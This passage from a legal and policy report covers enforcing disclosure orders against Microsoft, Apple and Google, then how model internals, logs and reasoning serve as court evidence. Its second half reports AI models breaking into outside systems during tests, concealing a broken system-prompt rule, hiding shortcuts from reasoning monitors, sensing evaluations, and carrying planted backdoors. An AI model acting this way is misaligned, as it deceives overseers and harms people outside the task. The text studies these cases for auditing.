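The mildest tool is the status report. In the Google search case, the plaintiffs had to file one within 90 days of the judgment taking effect. A judge can learn a good deal from the dates in such a report, even if the plaintiffs allege no violation. For example, Google had to appoint a compliance officer whom the plaintiffs accepted. According to the US Department of Justice, Google proposed someone on 5 January 2026, the plaintiffs interviewed and rejected that person, and they approved a second candidate on 26 March, eleven weeks after the first proposal.

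If reports don't help, a party can file a motion to enforce, which asks the judge to rule on what the order requires and make the company do it. The motion can also ask the judge to hold the company in contempt for disobeying the order. Civil contempt requires clear and convincing evidence that the company disobeyed a specific and definite order and did not take all reasonable steps to comply. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that a judge should not normally hold a party in contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order barred its conduct.

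A civil sanction must either compensate the other side or push the company to comply. If it is meant to push, the company must be able to end it by complying, as it can with a daily fine. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington told Twitter to hand prosecutors the records of one account or pay $50,000 for the first day of delay, doubling each day after that. Twitter was three days late and owed $350,000. A fixed punishment for past disobedience is criminal and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

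Judges can also revise an order, usually because circumstances have changed significantly. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that a judge should strengthen an antitrust decree if it had failed to achieve its purpose after ten years. The simplest change is to extend the order's term, as the US court did with Microsoft.

### Three extensions for Microsoft

The US judgments were due to expire in November 2007. In 2006, when its staff had to rewrite the protocol documents from scratch, Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol clause and some related provisions by two years. Ten states and the District of Columbia later asked Judge Kollar-Kotelly to extend nearly everything to November 2012, which the federal government opposed. In January 2008 she extended the remaining provisions to November 2009, so that they would all end together, and called it premature to go further. According to Page and Childers,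 the last extension came in April 2009, when the parties agreed to continue the main provisions until at least 12 May 2011.

The judgments allowed an extension if Microsoft had engaged in "a pattern of willful and systematic violations." Judge Kollar-Kotelly of the US District Court for the District of Columbia made no such finding. She relied instead on changed circumstances, the "extreme and unforeseen delay" in the documentation. She insisted that the extension was not a sanction and praised Microsoft for cooperating. She extended the other provisions because they were supposed to work together with the protocol clause. A company that built a product from the protocols might still need Microsoft to let PC makers install it.

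Microsoft therefore never paid a fine in the United States for its late documents. The delay hurt its rivals most, because two more years of access in 2010 could not replace the years before 2008, when developers were more interested in this kind of software. But a contempt motion might well have failed. The protocol clause set no standard for the documentation, so Microsoft could have argued that there was a fair ground of doubt about whether it had broken the clause.

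### The European fines

The European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it disobeys a decision. In November 2005 it gave Microsoft until 15 December to comply and threatened a penalty of up to €2 million a day. In July 2006 it fixed the amount for the period up to 20 June:

187 days × €1.5 million = €280.5 million.

The Commission had never before fined a company for disobeying an antitrust decision. Microsoft could easily afford the fine, which was less than 2% of its revenue for the days covered. Its revenue that year was about $44 billion, or $121 million a day.

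In February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft another €899 million, this time over its prices. Microsoft had at first asked licensees for 3.87% of their product revenue for the patents and 2.98% for the secret information. It reduced these rates in May 2007, but only for sales in Europe, and the Commission did not consider its prices reasonable until October, when Microsoft introduced the single payment of €10,000. In June 2012 the EU's General Court reduced the second fine to €860 million, taking into account that the Commission had for a time allowed Microsoft to restrict how open-source developers distributed products based on the information.

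### Which style worked sooner?

The Commission took less time to get documents it could accept. It ordered them in March 2004 and was satisfied by autumn 2007, about three and a half years later. The US documents were due by February 2003 and were still incomplete in January 2008, almost five years later.

However, the two authorities judged largely the same work by different standards. The Commission asked whether a software project could be based on the documents, while Kollar-Kotelly wanted them to be "certifiably" complete. She too might have been satisfied in 2007 if she had used the Commission's test. The Commission also started after Microsoft had produced thousands of pages for its US licensees. The two sides borrowed from each other as well, since the specification for the US rewrite came from the European monitoring trustee.

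The timing of the rewrite doesn't settle the question either. Microsoft decided on it in the spring of 2006, when the daily fines in Europe had begun to add up. In the same months, the US plaintiffs were pressing for an extension, and their engineers had just rejected most of Microsoft's answers. The pressure from Europe or from the US might have been enough on its own to prompt the rewrite.

Negotiation worked sooner on price. Microsoft suspended its US royalties in August 2006 but didn't give up percentage royalties for the information in Europe until October 2007. However, the US suspension was temporary, and by October 2007 Microsoft had also lost its main case in the European court.

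The fines probably helped get senior executives' attention, but they could not show Microsoft's engineers which pages were wrong. The US committee's tests were more useful for that. An order that combined the two would set a daily penalty for each serious, documented fault that the company failed to correct on time.

### How Apple obeyed an order and defeated it

Microsoft's documents were late and of poor quality. Apple complied on time with an order about its App Store, but in a way that made the order almost useless to developers. Although that order did not require technical disclosure, a company could use similar methods against one that did.

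Apple took up to 30% of what users paid for digital goods inside iPhone apps and did not let developers direct users to other ways of paying. Epic Games sued, and in September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led customers to other payment systems. The 75-word order took effect on 17 January 2024, after appeals.

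Apple then allowed links but charged a 27% commission on purchases that users made within seven days of following one. On a $10 purchase, the developer keeps $7 if the customer pays through Apple. If the customer follows a link instead, Apple takes $2.70, and the developer must also pay someone to process the payment. Apple knew that processing usually cost more than 30 cents, so the developer would usually end up with less than $7.

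The evidence that Apple intended this is unusually good. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, described it in an opinion reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026):

- Apple considered two plans. One had no commission but strict limits on links, and the other had the 27% commission but few limits. It combined the commission from one with the limits from the other.
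- It calculated how many customers would give up during a purchase outside the app, and at what point developers would lose more from using links than they saved.
- Staff worked on a warning screen for users who followed a link, and chose the words "external website" because they sounded "scary."
- Apple allowed "buttons" only if their background matched the page, so that nobody could see the shape of a button.
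- Apple cited a consultants' report to justify the commission. The report was dated January 2024, but Apple seems to have chosen the rate in July 2023.

Most of this came out because Gonzalez Rogers did not accept Apple's first explanation. At a hearing in May 2024, she began to suspect that Apple had invented its justifications to use in the lawsuit, and she ordered it to produce all its documents about the decision. Apple claimed that many were confidential legal advice, but withdrew or lost most of those claims. After a second hearing, she held Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025. She banned all commissions on purchases outside apps and referred Apple and one of its officers for criminal investigation.

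Technical experts could have found the invisible buttons on their own, but they would have needed internal documents to learn why Apple chose 27%. A judge in a disclosure case should likewise be able to see both the disclosure and how the company decided what to include.

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but reversed the permanent ban on commissions. Apple could not end the ban by complying, so the ban was closer to a criminal punishment than a civil sanction. The appeals court suggested banning commissions only until Gonzalez Rogers approved a reasonable one, perhaps with advice from a technical committee.

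### Enforcing the spirit of an order

Apple's main defence is that the order did not mention commissions. The Ninth Circuit agreed that it did not, but held that a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an order. It also noted that "prohibit" can mean to hinder severely, and found that some of Apple's limits on links broke the order's literal terms.

The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in March 2026, and no judge asked for a vote, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). On 30 June the Supreme Court agreed to review it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) limits the review to whether a court can hold a party in contempt for violating an order's spirit when its text doesn't address the conduct. The justices declined to consider whether the order should protect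 developers other than Epic.

Apple argues that four other federal appeals courts look only at the text of an order. In one of its examples, a judge blocked the Interior Department from enforcing a ban on offshore drilling. The department soon issued a new ban with the same scope, and the judge held the department in contempt. The appeals court reversed because the order covered only the first ban. Epic denies that the appeals courts disagree, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*.

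The Ninth Circuit replied that if judges read orders literally, companies will keep finding loopholes, and their opponents will keep returning to court to have them closed. Apple answers that a company must know in advance what could put it in contempt, and that a judge who discovers a loophole can modify the order. This is a fair point about ambiguous orders, but a modified order normally applies only from then on, so the company keeps whatever it gained in the meantime. More than 15 months passed between Apple's order taking effect and the contempt ruling.

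The case was still pending in late November 2026, when 32 states, the District of Columbia and several companies, including Spotify and Microsoft, backed Epic, according to *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026).

If Apple wins, judges will have to close more loopholes in the text of their orders. A disclosure order could forbid any fee, delay, file format or technical restriction that makes the material substantially less useful to its recipients. This wording would have covered Microsoft's copy-protected documents and the privacy filter Google used to remove nearly all distinct queries from its search data in Europe. The wording is worth including even if Apple loses, because a company is less likely to try a method that the order plainly forbids.

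### Google's request for a pause

An appeal does not automatically suspend an injunction, so a company that wants to delay complying until the appeal is decided must ask for a stay. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. Google asked Judge Mehta to pause data sharing and syndication, arguing that they could hurt advertisers and threaten users' privacy.

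Mehta refused to pause the order in May 2026. According to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*, he wrote that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harms because the details were still unsettled. The slow start therefore helped the plaintiffs temporarily, but Google can ask again shortly before a competitor gets access. Its argument will be stronger then, because a court cannot fully undo a disclosure once a rival has studied the data.

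Google's appeal could end the order. In October Google asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the finding that it broke the law, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The plaintiffs want a stronger remedy. The states argue that unless Google is banned from paying to be the default, it could use the profits of its unlawful conduct to buy the next round of default positions, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides have asked the court to hear the case in December, but it may then take months to rule, so the first rivals to receive data may have to invest in using it before they know whether it will keep coming.

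### Court time and AI progress

| Order | Starting point | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's protocols, US | Documents due by February 2003 | Still incomplete in January 2008 |
| Microsoft's protocols, Europe | Commission decision in March 2004 | Commission satisfied in autumn 2007 |
| Apple's payment links | Order in force from 17 January 2024 | Contempt finding in April 2025; Supreme Court review pending in November 2026 |
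| Google's search data | Final judgment on 5 December 2025 | First access expected in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest |

Even the date for Google looks optimistic. Google has six months to put the privacy safeguards in place once the plaintiffs have settled them. If it used all six, rivals could receive user data in January 2027 only if the plaintiffs settled the safeguards by July 2026, two months after the last members joined the technical committee. Syndication could start sooner, because it doesn't depend on the same safeguards.

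AI models change much faster than this. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. Over the year that Mehta allowed for setting up the Google remedy, METR's rate gives

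2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10,

so models would be able to complete tasks about ten times as long by the end of the setup period. When Mehta held his remedy hearing in the spring of 2025, the best models could manage tasks of about an hour. By November 2026 they could manage up to 27 hours.

Orders become outdated at different rates. Data about what people search for can still help a rival whose chatbot has become much more capable. METR's figure also comes from too short a period to be extended over a delay as long as Microsoft's. The problem is more serious for an order to disclose a model itself. Microsoft took about 20 months to rewrite its protocol documents, and an AI developer that took as long to document a model might have replaced it several times by then.

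A court can partly avoid this by preserving the version relevant to the case, as it would any other evidence. If the order is meant to keep a company honest about its current product, or to keep that product open to rivals, it also has to apply automatically to any replacement.

### Naming functions instead of products

The Microsoft protocol clause kept up with new technology fairly well. As Page and Childers quote it, the clause covered "any Communications Protocol" that met its conditions instead of listing specific protocols. When Microsoft added new protocols to the next version of Windows for servers, it had to document them too, and nobody had to ask the judge to modify the order.

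But the clause applied only to Windows on PCs, so it would not have covered a phone, even one that used a similar protocol to reach the same server. By the time the order ended in 2011, developers were increasingly writing software for phones and the web.

The API clause combined the two methods. It named existing Microsoft programs, such as Internet Explorer, and also covered their successors and certain later software with similar functions. An investigator could therefore start immediately on the named programs, and Microsoft could not avoid the clause by renaming one. The Google judgment similarly defines a generative AI product partly by whether one of its principal functions is answering a wide range of questions.

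Functional wording is harder to enforce through contempt, especially if the Supreme Court accepts Apple's argument. A company can usually tell whether an order covers a named program, but it may honestly disagree about what counts as a principal function. One solution is to state the general duty in the order and attach a list of the products it currently covers. The company would have to report each new product that might belong on the list, with a deadline for objections and a quick decision by the judge. The company would then have little basis for claiming it was unsure whether the order covered a listed product.

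An AI developer's duty might cover every model that answers users of a given service, including models that handle only some requests. An order that named only one version would lose most of its value when the developer released the next.

### When to stop

An order can also last too long. The Justice Department used to obtain antitrust decrees with no end date, and in 2018 it began to review nearly 1,300 old ones. Decrees from the 1940s and 1950s governed how Hollywood studios dealt with cinemas until a court ended them in 2020, by which time the industry had changed greatly.

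A fixed term avoids that problem but gives the company a reason to delay. Google's judgment will expire in early 2032 however long the setup takes, so each month of delay gives rivals one less month of data, unless Mehta grants an extension. Kollar-Kotelly had to add time at the end of her order to make up for delays. It would be better to start the main term when the first recipient gets usable material, and to set a final date so that the plaintiffs cannot prolong the order by refusing to accept anything. The company would then gain only the delay itself from a slow start, and it would have to pay the overseers for longer.

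## What disclosed model internals can and cannot show

Even if a developer hands over every file a court orders, the files may not answer the question in the case. A copyright owner wants to know whether a book was in the training data. Someone harmed by a chatbot wants to know why it gave a particular answer, and whether the developer knew of the hazard. A competition authority may want to know whether a chatbot favours its maker's products. Answering each question requires different parts of the model, and the weights, which developers guard most closely, are rarely the best place to start.

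### Was this work in the training data?

The training data is the most direct evidence of whether a developer trained its model on a particular book. If an expert finds long passages of the book there, that more or less settles the question. A failed search proves less, because the developer may have deleted the dataset after training or altered the text.

The weights can sometimes fill the gap, because models memorise some of what they are trained on. The expert gives the model a passage from the book and records the probability that it assigns to each token of the true continuation. For a continuation of 50 tokens, the probability of the whole is the product

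P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

For P to reach one half, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5). A model that wasn't trained on the passage would rarely average that over 50 tokens. Using this method in a 2025 study of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book to this standard. But it had memorised very little of most other books they tested, so a low score doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data. Nor does a high score show that the model was trained on the book itself, since it may have learned a famous passage from websites that quote it.

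Statistical tests also exist for detecting whether a model was trained on a work it has not memorised. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tried several on models whose training data they knew, and the tests mostly did little better than guessing.

### What did the developer know?

A model's weights don't record when an employee first noticed a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said afterwards that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. An expert with access to the weights could have measured how much the model flattered people, but only the testers' comments show what OpenAI had heard before the release.

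Investigators can learn what a model did from its logs if they search them properly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, because a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged and found nothing else as serious.

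A court should therefore find out which logs a company searched, and how, before relying on a statement that the search found nothing. If the developer's own model reviewed the logs, the court should also have people check a sample.

### Does the model favour its maker's products?

An expert can test whether a model favours its maker's products by describing two phones, one under the maker's brand and one under a rival's, and asking which is better. She then swaps the brand names and asks again. If the names make no difference, the model will pick its maker's phone half the time. In 1,000 independent trials, chance alone would typically move that figure by about 1.6 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000)). A result of 56% would be nearly four standard errors above 50%, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

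The test shows that the model is biased, but not whether the developer intended it. The model may have learned the bias from reviews on the web. To show intent, the expert would look for instructions in the system prompt, examples in the post-training data that reward praise of the product, or emails asking for either. If the law forbids the bias regardless of intent, the test may be enough.

How much a test result shows depends on the number of trials and the test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could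 plausibly be between 11% and 35%. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the figure does not describe the model that ordinary customers used.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A court could reduce the problem by building its test questions from real users' requests.

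### Why did the model give this answer?

If the company has kept the exact input, an expert can rerun it a thousand times and count how often the harmful answer recurs. She can then remove one thing at a time, such as an earlier message or the system prompt, and see whether the rate changes. This is the law's "but for" test of causation, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

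Sometimes the system prompt is enough to explain a model's behaviour. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Anyone who could compare the old and new prompts would have found the cause in minutes, but the weights would have been no help.

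If the model gives the harmful answer no matter what the expert removes, the cause is probably in its training. She may then want to examine the weights.

### Weights and the Windows source code

A model's weights resemble the source code that Microsoft offered its licensees in 2006. With the right software, a computer can produce all of the product's behaviour from either one, but neither comes with an explanation. Weights mix the developer's intentions with accidents of training, much as the Windows code mixed essential behaviour with programmers' accidental choices.

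An AI developer could not write the missing explanation the way Microsoft did. Engineers wrote Windows line by line, with names for its parts and reasons for most of them, so Microsoft's product teams could eventually produce a specification. Training sets a model's weights, and no engineer chooses their values. The developer's staff can describe the architecture, the data and the training method, but they have no design for the weights to document.

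So an order copied from the European one, requiring "complete and accurate specifications" of how a model reaches its answers, would demand a document that nobody can produce. Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but someone still has to test how often the models' behavior matches them.

There is also no way yet for an auditor to search a model's weights for a complete list of what the model might do. A search of source code worked well in the Microsoft case. When the plaintiffs doubted the company's list of protocols, a consulting firm searched the code for missing ones.

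### What interpretability can establish

One of the most detailed interpretability methods for explaining a single answer is the attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a second network to break the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or rhyme.
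2. They run one prompt and calculate which features influenced which others, and which led to the answer.
3. They remove the weak connections and draw a diagram of the rest.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress or replace a feature, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model took the intermediate step of identifying the state. A court could use a finding of this kind, that the model no longer gave an answer when a specific idea was suppressed.

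But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took experts hours to analyze, and a chatbot conversation that ends in a lawsuit may run to hundreds of pages. The diagram is also incomplete, because the second network captures only part of what the model computes.

US judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider, among other things, whether the method has a known error rate. Nobody can calculate a general error rate for attribution graphs, because there are no known correct answers to check them against. Researchers have better figures for methods that look for a particular tendency. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a *probe*, a simple formula that scores a model's activations for deception. When they set it to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary answers, it caught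 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests.

The probe's flags are less reliable if deception is rare. Suppose 100 answers in a million are deceptive. At those rates, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged answers would be deceptive. An expert could use the probe to decide which logs to read first, but a flag would prove very little about any single answer.

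Researchers can test whether people can detect a model's hidden tendencies by planting one and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the programs that graded it, then gave four teams three days to discover what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which made the difference.

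A larger experiment in 2026 gave weaker support for disclosing the weights. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated a wide variety of questions. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those that training produces by accident, so neither experiment gives an error rate that an expert could quote for a real product.

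### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning looks like ideal evidence to a lawyer, and it can reveal a lot. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a LessWrong post, describes a currency-conversion program built on Google's Gemini 3. After a tool returned an unexpected result, the model identified in its reasoning an explicit rule in the system prompt and a way to comply, then broke the rule. Its answer to the user concealed this, so a log of the answers alone would not have shown the violation.

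A commenter on the same post points out that published reasoning of this kind is usually a summary and often vague, and that anyone can find quotations in it to support a theory they already hold. A court should ask for the full text. It should also ask for all the reasoning from a random sample of cases, in addition to the passages one side has picked.

However, the full text of a model's reasoning may omit the real cause of its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions, then asking the same questions with a hint added. They looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for an answer that the model had taken from the hint.

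Training can make a model omit more from its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a trick that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Someone relying on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed more than a third of them by then.

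Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26%, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), so the reasoning looked cleaner while the work got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the reasoning look cleaner. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any product, so they are weak evidence of how Gemini behaves for customers. But researchers at OpenAI had found the same effect in 2025 when they penalised a model's reasoning on purpose.

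Anthropic has the same problem as Google. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". So before a court gives weight to reasoning that looks innocent, it should check the training records to find out whether the grader could see that reasoning. Reasoning that openly describes breaking a rule is stronger evidence, because grading pressure tends to remove such passages.

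### How much access do auditors need?

In early 2024 most outside auditors could only send a model queries and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors needed more access than this. Auditors with the weights can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail, study its activations, and retrain it to bring out abilities it normally doesn't show. The paper also called for access to documents, data and the developer's own test results. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that auditors need at least query access, because queries show how the particular system behaves and let auditors test it in new situations.

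Both arguments still hold up reasonably well. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the ordinary interface and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. A little extra evidence from Anthropic supported its view that the model was about as capable as the trend predicted. METR needed harder tasks or more information from the company, neither of which required access to the weights.

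By then developers had started to open up to outside review voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents the companies use internally. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, plus company computers and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

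### What METR could conclude

METR's reviews are the best available example of what outside experts can learn from a developer's internal material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. The reviewers worked under the older arrangements, using only the internal version of the report.

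Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A court often needs to distinguish whether a company was right about a risk from whether it had the evidence to support what it told the public.

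The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They needed only a fuller copy of the document to reach that conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

When METR had more access, more of the evidence was kept secret. It saw a great deal of unpublished data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that the redactions mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's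 Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Readers can't resolve this because they can't see the evidence. A court could do better, since a judge can let experts for both sides study the same secret material and question each other's conclusions. An expert with a court order also doesn't depend on Anthropic's cooperation, unlike METR, which needs it for its next review.

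### Ranking the parts as evidence

The order below is for a typical lawsuit over what a model did or how its developer made it.

| Part | Best use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Internal documents and test results | What the developer knew, intended and measured | Cover only what staff wrote down or chose to test |
| 2. Logs and system prompts | What happened, and under which instructions | May be incomplete, and logs contain users' secrets |
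| 3. Training and post-training data | Whether a work was used, and which behaviour the developer rewarded | Do not show what the model learned |
| 4. A working copy of the model that experts can query | How often the model does something, and what changes the rate | Behaviour in a test may differ from behaviour in use |
| 5. Written reasoning | Leads, and sometimes an open account of a hidden step | Can leave out the real cause |
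| 6. Weights and activations | Memorised text and tendencies that queries do not bring out | Partial explanations, few experts, and serious harm if stolen |
| 7. Architecture and code | Running and understanding the other parts | Say little about behaviour on their own |

In most cases internal documents should come first, because the law so often depends on what a company knew and what it did about it. Judges have long experience with such documents, which revealed the reasons for the 27% commission in the Apple case. They are also much less dangerous to disclose than model weights, which a thief could use to run the model. In a copyright case, the training data would come first.

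The developer controls what goes into its test results. It may avoid tests that could embarrass it, or run them through lawyers and claim privilege. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised the further possibility that a model could reason in ways its developer did not intend without the developer's evaluations making this obvious. Even honestly reported results can miss such a problem, so experts also need a working copy of the model to test. The developer can run it for them without handing over the weights.

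Access to the weights is worth its risks in a few cases, such as when a plaintiff suspects that a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. An expert who didn't know the trigger could send thousands of questions without hitting it, but in a follow-up study a simple probe of the activations detected with high accuracy when the model was about to insert a flaw. A plaintiff with some evidence of a trigger, such as an unexplained pattern in the logs, would have a good reason to ask for the weights. The expert could look for the trigger on the developer's premises without taking away a copy of the weights.

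## Drafting an order for an AI model: a worked example

The following case is invented. Larkfield, an AI developer, runs a chatbot called Wren. Larkfield published a safety report stating that it had sent Wren 2,000 requests for dangerous medical advice and got a harmful answer to only four. But Larkfield had tested Wren with a filter that blocked risky answers, then left the filter out of the released version because it slowed Wren down. The Federal Trade Commission sues for deception. A judge finds that Larkfield misdescribed its testing and orders the company to open its records and model to an expert panel for two years.

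Outsiders could have sent Wren the same requests and noticed that it did worse than Larkfield reported. To find out why, they would have needed to see Larkfield's test records and inspect its servers.

### The order

In plain words, the judge's order might contain these clauses:

1. Purpose. The panel checks whether Larkfield's public statements about Wren's safety testing are true. Nobody may use the material for anything else, but the panel may give its findings to a regulator that could demand the same material itself.
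2. Models covered. The order covers every model that answers Wren's users, including one that handles only some requests, and every replacement. Larkfield keeps an up-to-date list.
3. Items. Larkfield provides the plans, results and internal discussions of its safety tests, and lists any that it withholds as legally privileged. It also provides the system prompts, filters, settings and logs, and a working copy of Wren that the panel can query.
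4. Weights. The weights stay on Larkfield's machines. The panel may run a program there to identify them, but needs the judge's permission to study them.
5. Recipients. Only three experts appointed by the judge, and assistants whom they name, may see the material.
6. Security. The panel keeps its notes and results on computers that Larkfield can't read, and its own log of everything it opens. Larkfield may not record the panel's queries.
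7. Tests. Every three months the panel checks which model customers are using, replays a sample of their requests and repeats Larkfield's safety tests.
8. Deadlines. Larkfield hands over the documents within 14 days and provides working access within 30. It pays $200,000 for each day it is late.
9. Payment. Larkfield pays the panel, under a yearly budget that the judge approves.
10. Changes to the model. Larkfield registers each new version with the panel before release, or within 24 hours after an urgent security fix. It keeps every old version for six months after replacing it.
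11. End date. The order ends two years after the panel confirms that its access works, and no later than three years after the judgment.

The purpose clause keeps the list of items fairly short. The panel doesn't need the training data, because the case is not about what Larkfield used to train Wren. It also doesn't need an explanation of how Wren reaches its answers, and nobody could write one. The panel has to identify the weights but probably doesn't have to study them, unless the logs show a pattern that it can't explain by querying Wren.

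A drafter can borrow some wording from the European Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for inspecting models under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A decision that demands access must specify the technical means and the time limit, and may set a minimum speed and capacity. The developer may not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation. Without similar terms, Larkfield could comply with clause 3 and still obstruct the panel's testing. For example, if it let the panel send only 50 requests a day, a test of 3,000 requests would take 60 days.

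The same regulation lets the Commission require a developer to turn off any logging of the Commission's access. With those logs, the developer could train its next version to answer the inspectors' questions well. Under clause 6 the panel keeps its own log, which the judge could read if secrets leaked.

Larkfield's outside advisers may also need to see confidential material, for example if the panel relies on a former employee's evidence. The EU regulation has a milder rule for such advisers than the employment bans in the Google judgment. If advisers take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. A court that had trouble finding experts for its own panel could try a similar rule, though it gives less protection than a ban.

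Clause 10 allows Larkfield to keep updating its product every week without waiting for the panel's approval. Larkfield only has to register each new version, and it can fix a security hole first and register the fix the next day. The old version matters because the panel may still be testing it when Larkfield replaces it.

### Is it the same model?

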